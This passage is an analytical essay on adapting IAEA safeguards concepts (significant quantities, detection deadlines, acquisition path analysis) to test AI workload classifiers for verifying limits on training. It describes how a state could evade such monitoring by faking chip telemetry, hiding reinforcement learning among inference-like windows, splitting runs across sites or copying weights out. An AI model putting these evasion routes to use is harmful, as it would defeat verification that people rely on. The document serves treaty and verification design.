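# Using IAEA acquisition path analysis and detection-probability goals to test AI workload classifiers

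## What nuclear safeguards check, and what a workload classifier would check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. To plan these measures, the agency identifies the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, a process called acquisition path analysis. It also sets goals for how much diverted material inspectors should detect, how soon and how reliably.

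Researchers have proposed similar verification for artificial intelligence, and several proposals involve a workload classifier, a system that infers from signals such as power use or network traffic what kind of computation is running. An agreement that restricted the training of new AI models but let existing ones run would need a tool like this, because a state could train a forbidden model in a data centre it had declared as serving customers. The people who built the first classifiers tested them against disguises they chose themselves. The IAEA decides what to look for more systematically, and much, but not all, of its method can be applied to chips.

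### What a safeguards agreement requires

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists cite as INFCIRC/153, is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. These agreements are called comprehensive because a state that has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it controls them.

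Safeguards start with the state, which runs its own accounting system for nuclear material. It sends the agency an initial report on all its material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Later reports record every change in the inventory and the result of every physical stocktaking. The state also gives the agency design information for each facility, which the agency uses to divide the site into material balance areas, zones for which it can compare the recorded stock with the stock present.

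Inspectors then check the declaration by examining the records, measuring material independently, watching the operator take samples and testing the calibration of the instruments. Paragraph 29 makes this accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as complements. Containment is the use of walls, vessels and seals to keep material in place or reveal tampering, and surveillance is watching for unreported movements. For each area, the agency's final result is the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, together with its limits of accuracy. If the state's explanations do not satisfy the agency, it can make a special inspection that goes beyond the routine ones.

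Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A significant quantity is roughly enough material that nobody can rule out a bomb. An IAEA booklet on safeguards lists three technical objectives that closely follow this wording: the significant quantity, timely detection, and a detection probability, which corresponds to the "risk" of detection.

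The words "purposes unknown" mean that inspectors only have to show that missing plutonium left peaceful use and that nobody has accounted for it, not that it went into a warhead. Under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors may find that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, which is a weaker finding than that diversion occurred. The Board must give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

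A declaration can also be accurate but incomplete. In March 1995, the IAEA's Board reiterated that safeguards should verify both the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations (IAEA, 2013). This means checking the material a state has listed and also looking for material and activities it never listed. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, gives inspectors wider access to look for what was not listed.

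### Training, inference and a limit on only one of them

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. In the forward pass, the model computes an output. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference means using a model while its weights stay fixed, and it consists only of forward passes.

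Both kinds of work are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A chip that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (an assumed round figure) performs 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and ten thousand of them perform 8.64 × 10<sup>23</sup>. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes governance proposals under which a training run above a set number of FLOP triggers registration, reporting or an audit. But you can't tell from the total what the chips were doing, because ten thousand chips answering customers' questions can perform as many operations in a day as ten thousand chips training a successor model.

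The main reason not to forbid both training and inference is that the economic value of existing models lies in inference. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years on training frontier models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips capable of such training and make inference-only chips instead. The older chips would have to be monitored until they left service. Members of the group point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that they were doing something like lucrative inference. The group offers this as a reason to think evasion would be hard, but it also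 describes the deception that a classifier would have to detect.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that verification tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He adds that better tools would allow them to be turned back on. He describes himself as a non-expert, but this argument does not depend on much expertise.

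No government has to decide this immediately. The United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus. Their September summit produced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought an incident notification mechanism was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Notification falls well short of verification because each side reports on itself.

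The companies have moved somewhat further, but toward checks by people with access to their models and records, whereas a workload classifier would rely on measurements of their hardware. Signatories of the White House's AI accord agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to argue for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. They include independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports, although Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

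UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. To confirm such a delay from the hardware alone, an outsider would have to tell a large training run apart from small ones and from ordinary customer traffic.

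### Where a classifier would fit

Computation is an awkward counterpart to plutonium. Diverted plutonium is missing from where it should be, but chips whose computing capacity is diverted stay in the rack, so an inspector who counts them finds them all. Once the computation has ended, only model weights and records remain, and the operator holds both.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to create the lasting evidence that AI training otherwise lacks. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how those weights were produced. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme is close to nuclear accountancy because inspectors could check a record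 after the event.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take in a wider set of tools and split the task much as the IAEA's Board did. The verifier must establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether inside known data centres or in hidden ones. (By large-scale they mean thousands of AI chips for several months.) They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

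- security features built into the chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- analogue sensors, which measure quantities such as power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. They also say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack stress-testing, and that states could probably circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances considerably.

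A workload classifier covers only the part of this scheme that concerns undeclared use inside a known data centre. It cannot find a secret data centre or determine whether a declared and permitted model is dangerous.

There are two ways to build a workload classifier. The obvious way is to collect labelled recordings of training and inference and fit a model that separates them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also describes matching activity to the known signatures of permitted workloads. Scher and Thiergart expect a large fraction of AI chips (usually called GPUs, for graphics processing units) to serve a fairly small number of popular models, so the list of signatures might stay manageable. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector of this second type, fitted only to recordings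 of work that the operator had declared. An alarm from this detector means that the activity does not look like what the operator declared, which is much nearer to the "purposes unknown" of paragraph 28 than a conventional classifier's finding that activity looks like training. The drawback is that the verifier needs a trustworthy recording of every permitted workload, made on hardware that the operator controls.

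### The signals, and the trouble with reinforcement learning

The easiest signals to collect come from the chip, which reports its power, temperature, clock speed and data transfers tens of times a second. But the operator's software reads those values. As Gargiulo and Kulp note, that software could invent them, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs, and no improvement in the classifier would help.

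They therefore clamped a current probe around the cable that feeds a single GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. An inspector could own such a probe, but installing it requires physical access and probably a continuing presence on site. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, probably limits its speed, so the current drops briefly and the dip has a distinctive spectrum.

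A whole building's power draw can also help show whether the chips inside are training a model. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly coupled work that requires strict synchronisation, while inference is more distributed and stays near its users. When thousands of chips run each training iteration in step, the building's power demand rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for this pattern. Their method needs only two power readings a second, but so far they have tested it only on simulated data.

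Network traffic is the other main candidate. During training, chips exchange gradients (the corrections that the backward pass produces) on a regular schedule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the internal network, invisible from outside, so the taps have to go between the chips inside the data centre.

All these signals work best when training runs a forward pass, a backward pass and an update in quick succession. Reinforcement learning departs from this pattern because the model first generates many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them, before the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference in the strict sense, because it uses only forward passes.

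In an illustrative case with assumed figures, generation fills 55 seconds of every minute and the gradient work fills the other five. If the classifier judges activity in five-second observation windows, each minute has twelve windows, and the gradient work can touch at most two of them. A classifier that labels the other ten "inference" is right about them, but could still miss the training run if the verifier decides by majority. A developer could also put generation on separate chips. Those chips would never run a backward pass, and the main physical sign of training would be the new weights that arrive periodically over the network.

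A better power sensor alone would probably not solve this. Scher and Thiergart expect signatures to depend little on the data, so that a model answering questions about sport looks much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, a model solving mathematics problems as part of its training may look much like one solving them for a customer. The experiments do not yet test this, because the training recordings of Gargiulo and Kulp and of Kimpson cover forms of fine-tuning (further training of a model with ordinary gradient steps) but no reinforcement learning. An agreement would have to define the violation at the level of the run and specify whether generation for later training counts towards it.

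### Missed violations and false alarms

Whatever the signal, the classifier produces a score and somebody sets a threshold for it. Four outcomes are then possible.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of the stated size occurred | Detection, with probability *P*<sub>D</sub> | Missed violation, 1 − *P*<sub>D</sub> |
| No violation occurred | False alarm, with probability *P*<sub>F</sub> | Correct silence, 1 − *P*<sub>F</sub> |

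The detection probability, *P*<sub>D</sub>, and the false alarm probability, *P*<sub>F</sub>, belong to different rows, so neither can be calculated from the other. Lowering the threshold raises both. The usual procedure is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, set the threshold to match it, and then measure the resulting detection probability. Kimpson, for example, scored windows of recorded declared work and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded.

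The rate per window differs from the rate of alarms, because Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. If windows were independent, a 5% chance for each would give about a 0.12% chance for any group of five. But each window lasts five seconds and a new one starts every second, so the windows overlap and are not independent, and the real alarm rate has to be measured. Detection rates also depend on the length of observation, so they mean little without a unit of time. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, yet over a whole day the tracker caught at least 87% of such runs.

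Because violations should be rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a verifier runs a thousand month-long checks of data centres, and only one check covers a violation. If we again assume figures for the classifier, this time *P*<sub>D</sub> = 90% and *P*<sub>F</sub> = 5% per check, the verifier should expect about 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. Treating each alarm as proof of cheating would wreck the agreement within months. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

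The remaining row, at the top of the table, refers to "a violation of the stated size" without giving a size. A verifier with a 90% chance of detecting an operator who makes no effort to hide still knows very little about the chance of detecting one who slows training down, mixes it with real customer traffic or spreads it over a year. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and Kimpson tried five, and both found gaps in what they had covered. A state planning to cheat would not limit itself to those disguises. Somebody has to decide which violations a classifier should be tested against before anyone can say whether it is good enough.

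## Setting the amount and the deadline for detection

The IAEA's answer to how big a violation inspectors should look for is a short list of masses. In its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA gives these significant quantities:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
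| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium. The first three materials are "direct-use", meaning a state could make a weapon from them without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The other two are "indirect-use". The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the mass a state would have to remove depends on the enrichment. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At about 4.5%, which is typical of power-reactor fuel, it takes about 1.7 tonnes of uranium to contain 75 kg.

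### Where the masses came from

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, trace the figures for direct-use material, which are older than most of the safeguards system, to a 1967 United Nations document and to an advisory group that recommended them to the IAEA. The figures are for a state's first nuclear weapon, not an experienced weapon state's best design. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki held 6.1 kg of plutonium, and government spokesmen usually gave 5 or 6 kg as the minimum for a simple first bomb. The IAEA added an allowance for material lost in manufacturing and set the plutonium figure at 8 kg.

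Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the agency to cut the direct-use values about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They argued that American designers knew by 1951 how to get a large explosion from much less material, and that enough of this knowledge had since become public that a safeguards system should assume any state has it. They also objected to the agency's allowance for manufacturing losses, which raises the quantity and so makes the standard laxer, even though a state could recover a good part of what it lost. And because a state can take material from several places, they thought the quantity should be well below what one weapon needs.

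Their example of a small plutonium fuel plant shows the effect of lowering the significant quantity. About 15 kg of plutonium a year stays in the plant's equipment, and the operator can measure it to within roughly 10%. After five years, the accumulated 75 kg is uncertain by 7.5 kg, just under one significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out.

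The agency did not contest the physics in its reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint. Its deputy director general, Bruno Pellaud, wrote that repeated reviews had considered mass, isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and found too little reason to change the values. He added that detection is a continuum, because inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. A spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, that member states set the benchmarks, and that the $68 million a year it spent on inspections could easily double if the threshold were lowered.

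Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, disagreed with the critics. He doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with less material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His objection is weaker for the IAEA, whose safeguards are aimed at states. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to four kilograms or less.

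The 2022 values are the ones Cochran and Paine attacked. It seems fairest to read a significant quantity as a planning value that the agency uses to decide how much inspection to pay for, and that was never a precise estimate of how much material a bomb needs. Anyone who sets a similar number for computation should expect the same argument, with technical experts pushing for a lower number and the people who pay for inspections resisting.

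### From conversion time to a deadline

A stolen quantity of plutonium is not yet a weapon. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal components, and calls this the conversion time. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set timeliness goals alongside these estimates, which the 2022 edition repeats unchanged:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
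|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are based on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the device.

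According to the 2001 edition, detection time "should correspond approximately" to conversion time, but for the most dangerous materials the match is loose. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components in ten days, and inspectors working to a one-month goal might not return for another three weeks. The goal therefore limits how long an abrupt diversion (one that takes the whole quantity at once) can go unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee a warning before the state has its components. A state that is unsure when inspectors will arrive also has to plan around that uncertainty.

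These deadlines were once much the same everywhere, because the agency's older inspection rules assumed that the means of conversion could not be ruled out in any state. The 2001 edition did allow longer goals for a state where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The agency has since moved to "state-level approaches", which fit the inspection plan to the individual state. The 2022 edition defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on a path to a weapon, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path. A state with no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel has a longer path than a state with one, so inspectors may have longer to detect the first step. For each step, the agency can then set a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within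 a given period.

### What happened when the deadline passed in Iran

The IAEA still uses one month as the deadline for detection for unirradiated highly enriched uranium. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the agency stopped its inspections that day. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency cited the one-month figure in a letter to Iran on 30 July, 47 days after inspections stopped, and said that verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue.

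The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, as of the day the attacks began. If all of it was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Because the uranium was in a pure compound, uranium hexafluoride, the estimated conversion time was one to three weeks.

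In November 2025, after five months without access, the IAEA called verification "long overdue", according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By June 2026, the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. In a further report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency stated that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as writing that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock more than a year earlier. This means inspectors no longer had an unbroken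 chain of evidence connecting the material they last measured to what is there now.

None of this proves that Iran diverted anything. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran blames the lack of access on the attacks and the threat of more. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China told the agency's Board in November that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats had ended. On 19 November the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. As of this latest exchange, the stock had gone unverified for about 17 months, against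 a goal of one month.

The case is somewhat relevant to chips because a timeliness goal requires the verifier to look often enough, and the verifier can miss it without any sign of cheating. If a power sensor in a data centre fails for a month, the verifier has missed a one-month goal whether or not anyone trained a model. That gap is also harder to repair than the one at Isfahan, where returning inspectors can at least weigh the uranium.

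The response was also slow. In June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities, citing failures to cooperate since 2019. The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

### Choosing a goal quantity of compute

For a classifier, the counterpart of a significant quantity is a goal quantity of compute, the amount of undeclared training computation that the verification system must detect. No agreement has set one, but a verifier could start from several limits on training that legislators and researchers have proposed for other purposes.

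Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer takes on extra duties but can dispute the presumption, and the threshold does not ban training above it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to define the models it covers.

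The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes lower figures. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

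The draft treaty is the closest of these to what a classifier test needs, because its limits are prohibitions. It also has a separate figure for post-training, much as the IAEA treats material differently depending on how far it is from a weapon. A state that starts with the weights of a strong model is somewhat like a state that starts with highly enriched uranium, since much of the work is already done. A single goal quantity for all training would be either far too high for post-training or so low that verifiers would have to investigate many harmless runs.

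The verifier also has to know which operations to count. A recital of the EU AI Act includes those used for generating synthetic data in the total, along with those used for pretraining and fine-tuning. If a treaty did the same, the operations used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would count towards the goal quantity. If it counted only gradient steps, a developer could do a great deal of reinforcement learning before reaching the limit.

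Cochran and Paine's point about multiple sources also applies here. Ten data centres each contributing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the same model would together reach 10<sup>25</sup>, and a test that measured only whether the classifier could detect 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at one site would not cover any of them. The goal for a single site should therefore be lower than the treaty's limit, unless the verifier can rule out training spread over several sites.

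### Why a fixed number goes stale

The dispute over plutonium was about design skill, because better designers need less material. Better training methods likewise let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that these improvements halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months.

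If that rate continued, the goal quantity that corresponds to a fixed capability would fall as

*G*(*t*) = *G*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>,

where *G*<sub>0</sub> is the original figure and *t* is the time in months. After two years, a goal of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is an eightfold cut, the same factor that Cochran and Paine asked for in plutonium and that the IAEA has not made in three decades. With a halving time of fourteen months the cut would be about threefold, and with five months about 28-fold.

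There are reasons not to extend this curve very far. The estimate measures how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do, and its data end in 2023. A treaty that restricted research as well as training could slow the improvement, but one that restricted only large training runs might push researchers to get more out of small ones. Faster chips don't change the goal quantity, but they shorten the time a state needs to reach it.

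The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A treaty between rivals would probably be harder to amend, since each reduction would mean more inspection of some party's data centres. The parties could agree in advance on a schedule of reductions that takes effect unless both sides vote to stop it. A classifier would then need retesting at each new threshold, because passing at 10<sup>25</sup> is little evidence that it would pass at 10<sup>24</sup>.

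### How quickly a data centre reaches the goal

To turn an amount into a deadline, the verifier needs to know how fast a site can compute. The example used from here on is an invented data centre with 10,000 identical chips, each with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. That is close to the advertised 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes that training uses 40% of the peak. The site then delivers

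10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per day.

The operator could divert all or part of this capacity. Diverting 10% might mean training on 1,000 chips all the time, or on all 10,000 for a tenth of each day. The example favors the operator by assuming that diverted work runs without interruption and is equally efficient whether the operator diverts 10% or all of the capacity.

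| Goal quantity (FLOP) | Time at full use | Time at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 289 days | 7.9 years |

These times are inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under three days. In the table's slowest case, a 10% share would take so long to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that the hardware would be obsolete first, although the operator could divert a larger share.

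Full use and a 10% share need different tests. At full use, the site stops serving customers, which produces a strong signal, but the verifier has only 29 days to detect it. The verifier has most of a year to detect a 10% share, but must find a much weaker signal inside ordinary traffic. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion for a similar reason.

### The last useful day for an alarm

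It would be a mistake to borrow the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, even though it is close to the 29 days at full use, because the two periods start at different points. A state that diverts uranium has the whole quantity before it starts converting it, so an alarm raised shortly after the diversion can still come in time. In training, the diversion itself produces the weights, so the model is finished when the operator has used the whole goal quantity, and no conversion time remains.

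A useful alarm therefore has to come before the diversion is complete, and early enough for somebody to act on it. Let *G* be the goal quantity, *C* the site's daily training capacity and *s* the diverted share. The diversion takes *G*/(*sC*) days. If the parties need *r* days to check an alarm, question the operator and stop the chips, the last useful day for the alarm is

*L* = *G*/(*sC*) − *r*.

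If *r* is 14 days, then for a goal of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the example site, *L* is about day 15 at full use and day 275 at a 10% share. By day 15 at full use, the operator has performed only about 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A classifier that requires the full 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before it raises an alarm would raise it too late, so the test should measure whether the classifier can detect roughly half that amount.

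The same calculation determines how often the verifier must review the sensor data. An operator could start training just after a review, so the interval between reviews cannot be longer than *L*. Weekly reviews give the verifier two chances to catch a full-use diversion by day 15, while monthly reviews may give none.

If the response takes 30 days, *L* is negative at full use, and even an alarm on the first day comes too late. Larger sites have the same problem with shorter response times. With a 14-day response and a goal of 10<sup>25</sup>, an operator with more than about 20,700 chips can finish before the parties finish responding, however good the classifier is. For a goal of 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold is about 2,070 chips.

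A faster response would help with this, but a better classifier wouldn't. Judging by Iran, 14 days is optimistic for any response that needs an international board's approval. The parties could agree beforehand that certain alarms cut the power to the chips at once, and argue about it afterward. This would be hard to accept if false alarms were common, because each one would interrupt a legitimate business. The parties could also limit how many chips an operator may connect in one cluster.

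Missing the deadline is worse for weights than for uranium because weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transmit in under half an hour (these figures are also assumed). The copy could be sent to another country or carried out on a drive. Inspectors who found out a week later could shut the data centre down, but they could not confirm that the operator had deleted every copy. Running the finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so the copies could be useful at sites too small to monitor.

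Stopping a run early does not remove all of this risk. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, so a run halted on day 20 leaves a partly trained model that somebody could continue training elsewhere. A model that has had half its training may already be quite capable, whereas half the plutonium needed for a bomb is not enough to build one. Pellaud's remark that detection is a continuum therefore fits the harm from diverted computation better than the harm from diverted plutonium.

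Late detection has some value, because an operator who expects exposure may decide not to start, and the other parties can respond politically. A classifier test should still record the day of each alarm and score late alarms separately. In the example, an alarm on day 20 of a full-use diversion would correctly identify the violation, but a 14-day response would stop the chips on day 34, five days after the model was finished.

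## Mapping a state's routes to the prohibited result

A goal quantity and a deadline specify the size and speed of a violation, but not where it happens. A state that wants a forbidden model could train it in a declared data centre, where a workload classifier might detect it, or somewhere with no classifier. The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium and uranium, and uses acquisition path analysis to address it.

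### From a state's capabilities to a list of objectives

After the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared weapons programme, it began in the early 1990s to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole. It has called this approach the state-level concept since 2004. Its 2013 report *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (GOV/2013/38) explains how the agency plans its work for a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

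Analysts start from what the state has, such as reactors, processing plants, stocks of material and relevant research. They learn this from the state's declarations, the agency's inspections, open sources such as satellite images and scientific papers, and occasionally other governments. They then identify every technically plausible path to weapon-usable material, assess the steps the state would have to take along each path, and rank the paths by importance. For each path they set technical objectives, which define what inspectors must be able to detect, and rank those too. They choose the inspection measures only after ranking the objectives.

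The analysis covers what a state could do, regardless of its intentions. It ends with acquiring the material for a nuclear weapon, so it doesn't cover building the weapon.

Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, sort the steps into four kinds. A state can divert declared material, misuse a declared facility, process material in a secret facility, or import material without declaring it. A path may combine several of these. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), or GOV/2014/41, gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One path to plutonium would have four steps:

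| Step | Kind | Technical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Diversion | Detect the diversion |
| Make the uranium into targets | Secret facility | Detect undeclared target manufacture |
| Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Misuse | Detect misuse of the reactor |
| Extract plutonium from the targets | Secret facility | Detect undeclared reprocessing |

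(Targets are pieces of uranium that the operator places in a reactor so that neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium.)

Because the state has to complete all four steps, inspectors only have to catch one in time and don't need to watch them all equally closely. If the state smuggled in uranium instead of diverting its own, the first objective in the table wouldn't help, but the other three would still apply. The agency therefore counts how many paths an objective covers when it sets priorities. It also considers the state's technical capabilities, how close the material is to use in a weapon, and whether inspectors have an effective way to meet the objective.

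The measures depend on the kind of step. To detect the diversion of spent reactor fuel, the IAEA relies on accountancy and inspections. If the state might secretly reprocess that fuel in the shielded room of a research reactor, inspectors also check that the building still matches its declared design. For work at an unknown location, the agency has to rely on open sources and, where the state has an Additional Protocol, on wider access. Where possible, the plan lists more than one measure for each objective so staff can compare costs.

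The IAEA used path analysis long before it adopted the state-level concept. In the 1980s it analysed how an operator could divert material from each type of facility, and turned the results into the Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules for how often and how thoroughly to inspect. But the criteria listed the inspection activities without the objectives behind them. The agency acknowledged in 2014 that its staff had come to focus on completing the activities.

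Something similar could easily happen to a classifier. Suppose a verifier accepts any classifier that detects twenty recorded disguises. Developers will improve their results on those twenty, and after a few years people may have forgotten why those were chosen. An objective such as "detect training of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at this site early enough to stop it" doesn't specify the disguises, so the twenty recordings serve as a sample of what an operator might try.

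### The argument over treating states differently

Because the state-level concept takes account of everything a state has, two states with identical reactors may receive different inspections. Some member states disliked this. *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021), published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says the heated disagreement began in 2012, when these states complained about both the concept and the way the agency had explained it. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all members sit, asked for a report. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the agency, describes the response to that report in September 2013 as "decidedly vitriolic". She adds that some states used the occasion to question measures the agency had relied on since the early 1990s. The agency held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and then issued the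 supplementary document.

Analysing each state separately is open to reasonable objection. An analyst has to decide which paths are plausible and how much each one matters, and political suspicion can influence even an honest analyst's decisions. Information from other governments increases this risk, because a rival can choose what to pass on. States that have signed the same kind of agreement might also expect the same inspections.

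The IAEA replied that it applies the same general objectives and the same procedure to every state with the same type of agreement. The results differ because the facilities differ. It limited the considerations specific to a state to six:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
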